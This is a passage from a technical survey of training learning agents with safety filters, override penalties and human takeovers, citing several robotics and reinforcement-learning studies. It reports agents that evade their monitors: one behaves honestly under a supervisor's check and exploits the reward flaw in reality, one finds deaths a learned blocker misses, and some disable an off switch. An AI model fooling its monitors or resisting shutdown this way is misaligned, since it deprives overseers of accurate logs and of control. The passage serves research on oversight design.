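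The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the policy behaves elsewhere before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt tested such a supervisor in a small task. The policy chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and the exploit earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and the exploit earns 3.

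If the policy is about to work in reality, the supervisor first runs it in the simulation. If the policy uses the exploit there, the supervisor replaces its real action with "abort", which earns −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same behaviour from it every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
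|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that always chose reality and worked honestly would average 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned one. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa accounted for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, so it avoided the place where the supervisor was watching and used the exploit in the simulation.

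The evolution strategy, which tries variations of the whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward, produced a policy that passed the check and then exploited the flaw in reality, which is evasion. Nobody had added a penalty for being caught, but the forced abort took 3 points from the policy, which had the same effect.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa may be preferable here despite earning the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The override log for these two would be full of attempts at the exploit, while the log for the evolution strategy would be empty. A developer who judged the policies by their override counts would therefore pick the evolution strategy's policy, which had learned to deceive the supervisor.

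Disregarding changes to its actions is a disadvantage for a policy when those changes are a hazard it should avoid. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a second task, where a robot crossing a grid can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. The algorithms that disregarded changes to their actions drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. In a third task, a supervisor could stop the robot unless the robot first disabled its off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch, and the algorithms that disregarded changes to their actions left it alone.

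A developer using Q-learning can choose between these behaviours by choosing which action to record. If the developer records the executed action, Q-learning treats the override as outside the task and learns as if it will not happen again. If the developer records the proposed action instead, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment's response to that proposal and adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposed action would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. Recording the proposed action works only when the override depends on the current situation and the policy's choice in it. The supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation does not meet this condition, because that override depends on what the policy would do in a different situation.

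Whether an algorithm is on-policy does not settle the matter. The repaired Sarsa is on-policy, yet it disregards overrides just as Q-learning does.

### Leaving the filter on

The proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect safety filter costs nothing in final performance relies on crediting the proposed action. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If *φ*(*s*, *a*) is the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes *a* in situation *s*, the policy receives the reward

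*r*_φ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)),

and the next situation likewise depends on *φ*(*s*, *a*). In the driving example, fast and slow both earn 5, as in the first row of the table. The policy receives no signal that an override has taken place.

The main step of the proof compares two problems. In one, the policy may propose anything and the filter corrects it. In the other, the policy may choose only safe actions. Because a perfect filter changes only unsafe proposals, the actions that can result are the same in both problems. Whatever values the later situations have, the best choice is therefore worth the same in both:

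max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) + *γV*(*s*′)] = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γV*(*s*′)],

where *V*(*s*′) is the expected value of the situation that follows. Because *γ* is below 1, repeating this calculation shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates until only one set of values remains. Both problems must then have the same best values. It follows that a policy within some margin *ε* of the best in the filtered problem is, with the filter on, also within *ε* of the best safe policy.

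The strongest argument for not feeding overrides back while the filter stays on is that a policy trained without regard to the filter can still reach the best performance that safety allows. The developer therefore doesn't need to train it on which proposals were unsafe. Under the same assumptions, a penalty for overrides could not raise that maximum, and it would not lower it either, because the policy can always avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. The penalty's main benefit would be to make the policy less dependent on the filter.

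The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. Besides a perfect filter and a safe start, it requires the same filter in training and in use, bounded rewards, and a learning algorithm that explores enough to converge. If the filter also blocked a safe medium speed that earns 7, the best filtered policy would earn 5 instead of 7. If the filter sometimes missed an unsafe action that earned 8, the policy would get full credit for it and learn to look for more actions that the filter misses. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code falls far short of what the theorem requires.

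The filter must also respond in the same way throughout training. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proofs carry over to learning with a shield only if the shield chooses among safe replacements with fixed probabilities. This assumption does not hold if a human monitor becomes less attentive over a session or a developer updates the monitor halfway through training.

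The policy may also need the shield's state as an input. In the water tank, whether the valve may close depends partly on how long it has been open. If the policy's only input is the water level, the shield will sometimes override a proposal and sometimes allow the same proposal at the same level.

Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among obstacles or circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely within a fixed number of steps. No violations occurred in the runs that used it. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a situation was safe, let some violations through, though fewer than in training without a filter. Policies trained with this second filter still received at least as much reward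 as the unfiltered ones, so a policy can perform well even when the theorem's assumptions are not met exactly, although complete safety requires a valid filter.

Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the policy and the filter together. A developer who does so also has to plan for the filter failing. Anthropic did this by having Claude Code refuse commands when its classifier is unavailable.

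## Penalising overridden actions in robots and games

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not lower the best reward a policy can earn, but overrides can make it harder for the policy to find the actions that earn it. Suppose a car earns 0.1 points per km/h on a bend where any speed above 50 km/h is unsafe, and the filter cuts every higher speed to 50. Every proposal above 50 then earns 5 points, so a policy that proposes 90 and tries small variations, such as 88 and 92, gets no signal to slow down.

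Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, a study of projection filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Aliasing can reduce reward even if the filter always works. If ice made 40 km/h the best speed on the bend, a policy stuck at 90 would still drive at 50.

A penalty for overrides separates the proposals again. The last three columns of the table show what each proposal earns on the dry bend.

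| Proposed speed | Speed driven | No penalty | Constant penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.01 × (change in speed)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 km/h | 50 km/h | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 90 km/h | 50 km/h | 5 | 4 | −11 |

The constant penalty helps a policy that sometimes proposes a safe speed, because a safe proposal earns 5 points and an overridden one earns 4. It doesn't help a policy that only tries speeds around 90. The penalty in the last column grows with the size of the correction, so proposing 88 earns more than proposing 90, and the policy can gradually learn to propose lower speeds.

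Many algorithms for continuous actions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward from each action, and then shift the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Under aliasing, an accurate critic gives the same estimate for every unsafe action that the filter maps to the same safe one, so the policy has no slope to follow among those actions. In a demonstration with a simulated four-rotor drone, Markgraf and colleagues updated a policy 50 times and it never reached the safe set. Even after projection, its action was worse than the best safe one. An inaccurate critic may do better because its errors can create a slope.

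Some developers instead build the projection into the policy as its last step and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Moving the proposal in the direction that leads back to the safe set does not change the executed action, so the policy gets no training signal in that direction, however good or bad the critic is. Subtracting a penalty from the reward does not solve this, so they add a separate penalty to the policy's training objective. Markgraf and colleagues found that the design with this added penalty matched or beat a penalised policy that treated the filter as part of the environment, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

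### Forms of penalty

If the policy proposes *a* and the filter carries out *ã*, a developer who penalises overrides trains the policy on the reward

*r*(*s*, *ã*) − *h*,

where *h* is zero if the filter left the action alone. Otherwise *h* usually takes one of these forms:

- **Constant:** *h* = *c*, the same for every override.
- **Proportional to the correction:** *h* = *w* × ‖*a* − *ã*‖², the squared distance between the two actions times a weight *w*.
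- **Filter-specific:** *h* depends on a number that the filter calculates. For the delivery drone's shield it could be *w* × (risk of collision − threshold).

A constant penalty requires knowing only whether the monitor overrode the action, while a proportional penalty also requires a meaningful distance between the proposed action and its replacement. Such a distance exists for speeds and steering angles but not for most commands a coding agent might run. Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a tiny steering correction can prevent a crash. A filter-specific penalty can measure the danger more directly, but the developer cannot reuse it with a filter that calculates something else.

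In the car example, any weight above zero makes 50 km/h the best proposal. Real training runs are more sensitive to the weight, and developers usually choose it by trying several values.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* benchmarked five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each, on a simulated quadrotor that has to hold its position. Policies trained with a simple constant penalty needed the fewest interventions, whether the safety mechanism used projection or substituted a random safe action. They also earned more reward than the average for policies trained with no safety mechanism.

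Without a penalty, projection did much worse than random substitution. A random safe action is usually a poor one, so being overridden may already have acted as a mild penalty, whereas projection often gives the policy a decent action without penalising it.

Hovering is a favourable test because the position that earns the most reward is also a safe one. Markgraf and colleagues added tasks where reward and safety conflict. With the A2C algorithm, a proportional penalty clearly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved it at controlling a building's heating and electricity costs. The penalty slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. The unpenalised policy was already good at that task, and the penalty was hard to balance against the reward for a short route.

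### Flying with and without the filter

The weight also determines how much the policy depends on its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, around a figure of eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. The drone earned up to 1 point per time step for staying near the path, for a maximum of 250.

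The filter simulated the next 20 steps and made the smallest change that kept the drone within its limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined it with a proportional penalty and started each training flight from a state the filter could certify as safe. They trained five policies for each penalty weight and tested them from 100 starting states.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
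|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policies trained at weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 perform almost identically with the filter on, but those trained at 0.1 and 1 can barely fly with it off. At those two weights, the penalty was probably too small to make the policies learn to fly well instead of sending poor commands for the filter to correct. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the score by about 3 points, although scores without the filter still varied widely.

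The drone could score well without the filter and still fly unsafely. Every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, though less often at higher penalty weights. The policy trained with no filter and no penalty scored better without the filter because it could follow the path past the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise leaving the filter on even after penalising corrections.

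They also trained policies without a filter and penalised actual violations of the limits instead. The best of these scored 210 when flown with the filter, about 2% below the best policy trained with it. During training, however, it broke the limits in 67% of steps, compared with 0.22% for the filtered policies. The filtered policies still broke the limits sometimes because the researchers had softened them so that the filter could always find a solution.

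On a real Crazyflie, a policy trained with no filter or penalty averaged 264 out of a possible 375 over five flights. Penalising violations raised that to 312, and training with the filter and a correction penalty of weight 1 raised it to 316. In both settings, penalising the harm itself could provide most of the gain in the final score, as long as the developer could accept the harm during training.

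### A guarantee for the policy alone

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a penalty for developers who do intend to remove the monitor, perhaps because it needs too much computing power to run in the field. Their method starts from a backup policy that is safe but need not be good at the task, such as one that brakes to a stop. The monitor estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes action *a* and the backup policy drives from then on. It intervenes when

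*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, backup) > *η*,

that is, when the proposed action is more dangerous than handing over at once by more than a threshold *η*. Because the rule compares the two risks, it does not intervene where the backup policy would be no safer.

After an intervention, the backup policy takes the robot to safety, but the training data record the episode as ending at the intervention with a reward of −1. The monitored policy loses that point and any reward it might have earned later. It also gets no credit for what the backup policy does, so proposing an unsafe action can never look as good as proposing the safe one.

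Wagener and colleagues proved what this does for a policy that runs alone. Let *c* be the size of the penalty, with ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let *P* be the chance that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and *ε* the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the maximum in the penalised task. Then

reward lost compared with the best policy ≤ (*c* + 1/(1 − *γ*)) × *P* + *ε*

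chance of failure alone ≤ chance of failure with the monitor + *ε*/*c*.

The proof of the second line rests on two facts. A policy behaves the same with or without the monitor until the first intervention. And each avoidable intervention costs at least *c*, so a policy within *ε* of the maximum can trigger one with a probability of at most *ε*/*c*. (All these probabilities give more weight to the near future, through *γ*.)

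Suppose *γ* is 0.99, which caps the total reward at 100, *P* is 1% and *ε* is 0.2. With a penalty of 1, the policy gives up at most 1.21 points of reward and its chance of failure rises by at most 20 percentage points. With a penalty of 10, the limits are 1.30 points and 2 percentage points. A large penalty therefore limits the risk of failure much more tightly for very little reward lost, assuming training still gets just as close to the maximum. In the drone experiments, however, policies trained without a filter failed to learn the task when the penalty for a violation exceeded 1.

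The guarantee has two other conditions. The monitor's risk estimates must be accurate or too high, because small underestimates add up over time. If *γ* is 0.99, underestimating the risk by 0.001 per step can add 10 percentage points to the bound on failure. The monitor must also leave the policy at least one permitted action in every situation where it might intervene. If every action in a situation triggers a penalty, the policy can't avoid the penalty once it gets there, and it may still go there if the reward earned along the way outweighs the penalty.

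In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner earned reward for speed but had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. One monitor predicted the height one step ahead. No violations occurred while it was on, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this monitor probably left some situations with no permitted action. A monitor that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own. Counting violations during training would not have revealed this difference.

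Later work has extended such guarantees to shields that have no model of their environment. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, train a critic to estimate future safety costs and use it to adjust the policy's action probabilities. They prove a bound on the expected cost during training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. Unlike the guarantee of Wagener and colleagues, which covers the policy after the monitor is removed, this one covers the policy with its shield.

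### A person, then a classifier

For many tasks nobody can write down the rules that a shield would need, but a person can recognise when a disaster is about to happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person's overrides could train both the policy and a replacement for the person. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

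One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the policy was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, a safe action replaced it, and the policy received a penalty instead of the reward. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and set its threshold low so that it would block too often rather than too rarely. The Blocker then took over from the researcher, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

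The policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by policies it had not been trained on, including a policy the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it.

Road Runner was harder because a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the policy learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed these deaths, presumably because its training images included nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost to that of a policy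 with no oversight.

The game-playing program evaded its monitor even though it had no information about it. The program was penalised for the deaths that the Blocker recognised but gained extra points from the one that the Blocker missed, and random exploration eventually led it to that one. The break-even condition had held for the familiar version of the exploit but failed for the new one.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths continued, but the rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, fifty times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight.

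Saunders and colleagues also tested some policies that, after the period of human oversight, were penalised for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward a policy could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The policies continued to cause them at a low rate.

In Pong, policies that were still training attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes, probably because they forgot earlier penalties. A policy that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops receiving examples of what happens there, and further training on the rest of the game can overwrite what it learned. Even after a policy had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped when the researchers ended training and made the policy always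 choose its most likely action. A developer who keeps training a policy for other purposes therefore cannot assume that an earlier penalty still works.

The method also becomes expensive as the policy improves. The human time needed to train a Blocker is

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A more effective penalty therefore leaves fewer overrides for improving the monitor.

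Current robotics work also gives the person's job to a learned system, but lets that system keep learning. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do and when to hand back control, and it trains alongside the policy. A person can still step in as a last resort. A monitor that keeps learning might catch a new exploit that a frozen Blocker would miss. But the policy then has to learn under a monitor that keeps changing, and a fall in overrides could come from a change in either the policy or the monitor.

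### Signs of too much penalty

Even with a perfect filter, a penalty can make a policy too cautious. Learning algorithms add random variation to their actions to explore, so a policy that aims exactly at the limit will often cross it. Suppose the car's proposed speeds vary around its intended speed with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. The intended speed that earns the most reward on average is just over 50 km/h with the table's penalty weight of 0.01, but about 40 km/h with a weight of 1. A car trained with a weight of 1 will still drive at about 40 km/h on a bend where 50 is safe, even after the developer switches off the random variation.

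The drone scores follow the same pattern. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowered the score with the filter on from 214 to 202, and the policy changed its commands much less from one moment to the next. Smoother commands are partly a benefit, since a policy pushing against its filter often makes flight jerky, but the lower score means the drone also followed the path less closely. Markgraf and colleagues likewise found that large weights could seriously harm performance on the pendulum, although a well-chosen weight improved it.

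A policy can also learn to avoid a whole region. In Space Invaders, the player starts on the left. After the human overseer blocked the policy from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it could not incur the penalty, and for many episodes never went near the other two barriers. Even a small penalty could cause this, because the algorithm counted every reward or penalty as one point.

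This avoidance left gaps in the override log as well as in the policy's play. Training the Blocker required examples of the policy shooting the middle and right-hand barriers, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for them would take 70 hours. They got the examples by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

A shield that is too strict can cause the same timid behaviour, and then reducing the penalty will not help. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a car whose shield can verify only trivial actions may end up parked at the side of the road forever. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example in which the developer accepts an average safety cost of 0.5, and the best policy takes a risky action half the time. A conventional shield judges each action separately and blocks the risky one every time. A developer can check whether the penalty or the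 shield is the cause by training once with the shield on and no penalty. If the policy is still timid, the shield needs changing.

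## Imitating the correction

A constant penalty marks 90 km/h as too fast for a bend but doesn't give a better speed. The filter's correction does, 50 km/h, and a developer can train the policy to propose that speed there without using a reward or a penalty. When the monitor is a person, the correction can be a whole manoeuvre, such as steering away from a wall and back to the middle of the road. Corrections also start from situations the policy's own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations rarely cover.

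### How errors build up

Engineers call training on demonstrations alone behavioural cloning. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in each situation that the expert would visit, and the task lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, the policy gets every step after its first mistake wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most *ε*, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

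*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is below the simpler limit *εT*². If *ε* is 0.01 and *T* is 100, the sum is 50.5 and the simpler limit is 100, which would mean that every step could be wrong. These are upper limits. A policy with an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and no ability to recover, gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

Now suppose the policy errs 1% of the time in the situations it reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. The expected number of wrong steps is then *εT*, or 1. Doubling the length of the task doubles this number but quadruples *εT*².

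Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to lower this second kind of error rate. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The current policy acts, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
2. An expert labels each situation with the right action.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the policy.

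In early rounds, a weighted coin toss can decide at each step whether the expert takes control, but the expert's average share of control over all rounds has to approach zero. The guarantee also requires a training method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data is one such method, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that gradient descent on each new batch can work too. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

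The limit of *εT* applies to the number of wrong steps, not the damage they do, and a single wrong step in a hundred may be enough to cause a crash. DAgger also does not guarantee an error rate of 1%. Situations that follow a mistake are often harder than those in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to match the expert in them, however many labels it gets.

### Letting the person take over

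DAgger is awkward for human experts. A person who supplies steering commands while the policy drives can't feel the effect of those commands, and when control switches at random between the two, the person experiences something like a delay in the steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that both problems make the labels worse. In their version, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, drives back to safety without interruption, and returns control to the policy.

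Only the steps under human control go into the training data, alongside the original demonstrations. Training minimises the average of

*ℓ*(*π*(*s*), *a*ₕ),

where *π*(*s*) is the policy's action in situation *s*, *a*ₕ is what the person did, and *ℓ* measures the difference. The main assumption is that the person can recognise danger and react in time. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't.

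Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 steps of ordinary human driving and then received up to 2,000 more labelled steps in each of five rounds. In the first 5,000 steps of testing, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these counts are too small to be conclusive.

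Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the disagreement between their outputs measured its uncertainty. The threshold was the average uncertainty recorded at the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. A developer could therefore use the same log of takeovers to improve the policy and to build another monitor.

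### Treating silence as approval

HG-DAgger discards the data from before the takeover. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, uses that data. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the person leaves the robot alone while its driving is good enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and steers the robot back to a good enough state. Not intervening therefore counts as approval, even if the person would have driven differently.

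EIL trains a cost score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. It divides the record into three groups, each with its own loss:

- **Good enough** (the policy's actions well before a takeover): max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*), which pushes the cost below a threshold *B*.
- **Bad** (the policy's last actions before a takeover): max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)), which pushes the cost above *B*.
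- **Correction** (the person's actions): the sum of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) over every other action *a*′, which makes the person's action the cheapest.

Training minimises the first two losses plus *λ* times the third. Spencer and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

They proved that at least one policy from the training rounds comes close to the lowest combined loss that any policy of its type could achieve. If training uses only the third loss, as HG-DAgger does, the guarantee covers only how well the policy copies recoveries. The policy may still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require a recovery, because the data include examples of steering away from a wall but not of keeping clear of one.

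An experiment with a one-tenth-scale car and a human supervisor partly supports this. Behavioural cloning never learned to take a right turn without collisions, even after 1,680 steps of human driving. EIL learned to do so after 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human. HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the human, but its final policy weaved down the track. Its steering was about twice as jerky as the person's, while EIL's was about 20% jerkier. HG-DAgger's policy had copied the sudden swerves that made up most of its training data.

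### Learning from the takeover alone

A person can often tell that a robot is doing a job badly without being able to do it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops imitation altogether. Its method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives the policy's last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. Unlike methods that add a penalty for overrides to a task reward, RLIF uses no task reward.

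Suppose a policy drives for 50 steps, then a person takes over and drives for 10 more. The three methods use this record as follows.

| Method | Steps 1–35 | Steps 36–49 | Step 50 | Steps 51–60, person driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Not used | Copied |
| EIL | Good enough | Bad | Bad | Copied |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0, not copied |

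RLIF assumes that takeovers are more likely when the policy acts badly. In the model that Luo and colleagues analyse, the person has a private estimate *Q* of how good each action is, and takes over with a high probability, such as 95%, when

*Q*(*s*, person's action) > *Q*(*s*, policy's action) + *δ*.

Otherwise the person takes over only 5% of the time. The estimate can be much better than the person's own driving.

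The main theorem for RLIF limits how far its policy can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from a term that grows with the tolerance *δ*, the limit is either the shortfall of the person's own actions or the shortfall of the policy behind their judgement, whichever is smaller. The matching limit for DAgger includes only the shortfall of the person's actions. If the person's judgement is perfect but their driving loses 30 points, this part of the limit is 0 for RLIF and 30 for DAgger.

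Simulations showed a gap of this kind. On a two-legged walking task where a near-optimal policy scores 100, Luo and colleagues used a simulated expert that scored only about 20. RLIF reached 103, while the best DAgger variant reached 20. But the expert chose when to step in using a near-optimal estimate of each action's value. RLIF scored 19 when the expert stepped in at random and 34 when the expert used an estimate learned from a very poor policy.

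Luo and colleagues also used a human operator and a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with a 95% success rate.

### Combining the signals

Two methods from 2025 use both the person's actions and the timing of the takeover. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained robots from scratch with about seven minutes of human supervision, or 2,000 steps. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the policy to copy the person's actions during takeovers and also trains a value network *Q*, where higher is now better. For each step under human control, the network minimises

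(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1)²,

where *a*ₙ is what the policy would have done. This raises the value of the correction towards 1 and lowers the value of the overridden proposal towards −1.

Steps without a takeover get no label of their own. Training moves the value of each action towards *γ* times the highest value available in the next situation, so an action that leads to a high-value situation gets a high value itself. This avoids EIL's fixed cut-off between good and bad steps.

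In one task, a delivery robot used camera and depth images to move along a corridor. Peng and colleagues compared its policy with a cloned one trained on the same amount of human data, and ran 20 trials of each test.

| Corridor test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping in an emergency | 60% | 100% |

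In a second task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person. The PVP4Real policy succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that the person had never made during training, while the cloned policy failed on every sharp turn. The real-world tests didn't include HG-DAgger or EIL, so they don't show how much lowering the value of overridden proposals contributed. In a driving simulator, PVP4Real completed more journeys than EIL with less help from the expert.

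Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, a 2025 paper on model-based intervention learning, calculate how much a silence is worth. Their model assumes that the person compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do, and subtracts the effort of taking over:

probability of a takeover = Φ(expected improvement − *c*).

Here *c* is the effort, and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the improvement is 3 and *c* is 1, there is a 98% chance that the person takes over, so silence is strong evidence that nothing was badly wrong. If *c* is 3 instead, the chance is only 50%, and silence is much weaker evidence.

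MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations of the robot. The loss gives equal weight to predicting when the person takes over and to copying what the person then does. MILE reached an 80% success rate on a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three recorded attempts each. HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods improved little on the same task.

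In simulation, MILE was best or tied for best on all four tasks, but the simulated people followed MILE's own model of when to take over. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested that model more fairly in a study with 10 participants, where it predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds and better than always guessing that the person would do nothing.

### Missed, late and poor corrections

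Treating silence as approval goes wrong when the person fails to notice a fault. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If a developer labelled their decisions as EIL does, a dangerous command would get more than six "good enough" labels for each "bad" one, and the policy would probably learn that the command is acceptable. RLIF has a similar problem because a step without a takeover earns 0, the highest possible reward, so an unnoticed fault scores as well as a perfect action.

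MILE can allow for a person who finds taking over tiresome, but not easily for one who misjudges the robot, because it assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this assumption as a limitation. HG-DAgger avoids the problem by ignoring the steps where the person doesn't intervene, but as a result it learns only recoveries. A developer could instead have a careful reviewer check a sample of the steps where the monitor didn't intervene, and count non-intervention as approval only in the kinds of situation where the monitor rarely missed anything.

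The person's strictness matters even if they notice everything. Spencer and colleagues varied strictness using a simulated supervisor. A very tolerant supervisor hardly ever took over, so the car received almost no objections or demonstrations and failed to learn. A very strict one had to do more of the driving and kept the car out of the varied situations that would have taught it most.

A late takeover causes a different error. Suppose the car in the 60-step example made its real mistake at step 30, when it entered a bend too fast. EIL labels step 30 as acceptable and steps 36 to 50 as bad, though by then the car may have had no good options left. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the emergency braking from step 51 onwards. Luo and colleagues object that a policy trained this way learns to brake hard just before a collision, when it should learn not to get that close. Starting the driver's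 manoeuvre earlier, as Ren and colleagues did, can reduce this problem.

Reinforcement learning can assign blame to earlier actions. With *γ* at 0.99, an action at step 30 that makes the takeover at step 50 certain has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. If the policy sometimes enters the bend slowly and avoids the takeover, entering slowly gets a value nearer to 0, and the policy can learn the difference. But this takes many attempts, and it becomes harder as the delay between the action and the takeover grows.

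The person's skill limits any method that copies their actions. PVP4Real assumes that human actions are optimal, and DAgger scored 20 on the walking task, about the same as its expert. Some automatic monitors provide even worse actions to copy. A shield that replaces unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones keeps the robot out of danger, but a policy trained to copy those replacements would learn to act at random.

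### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

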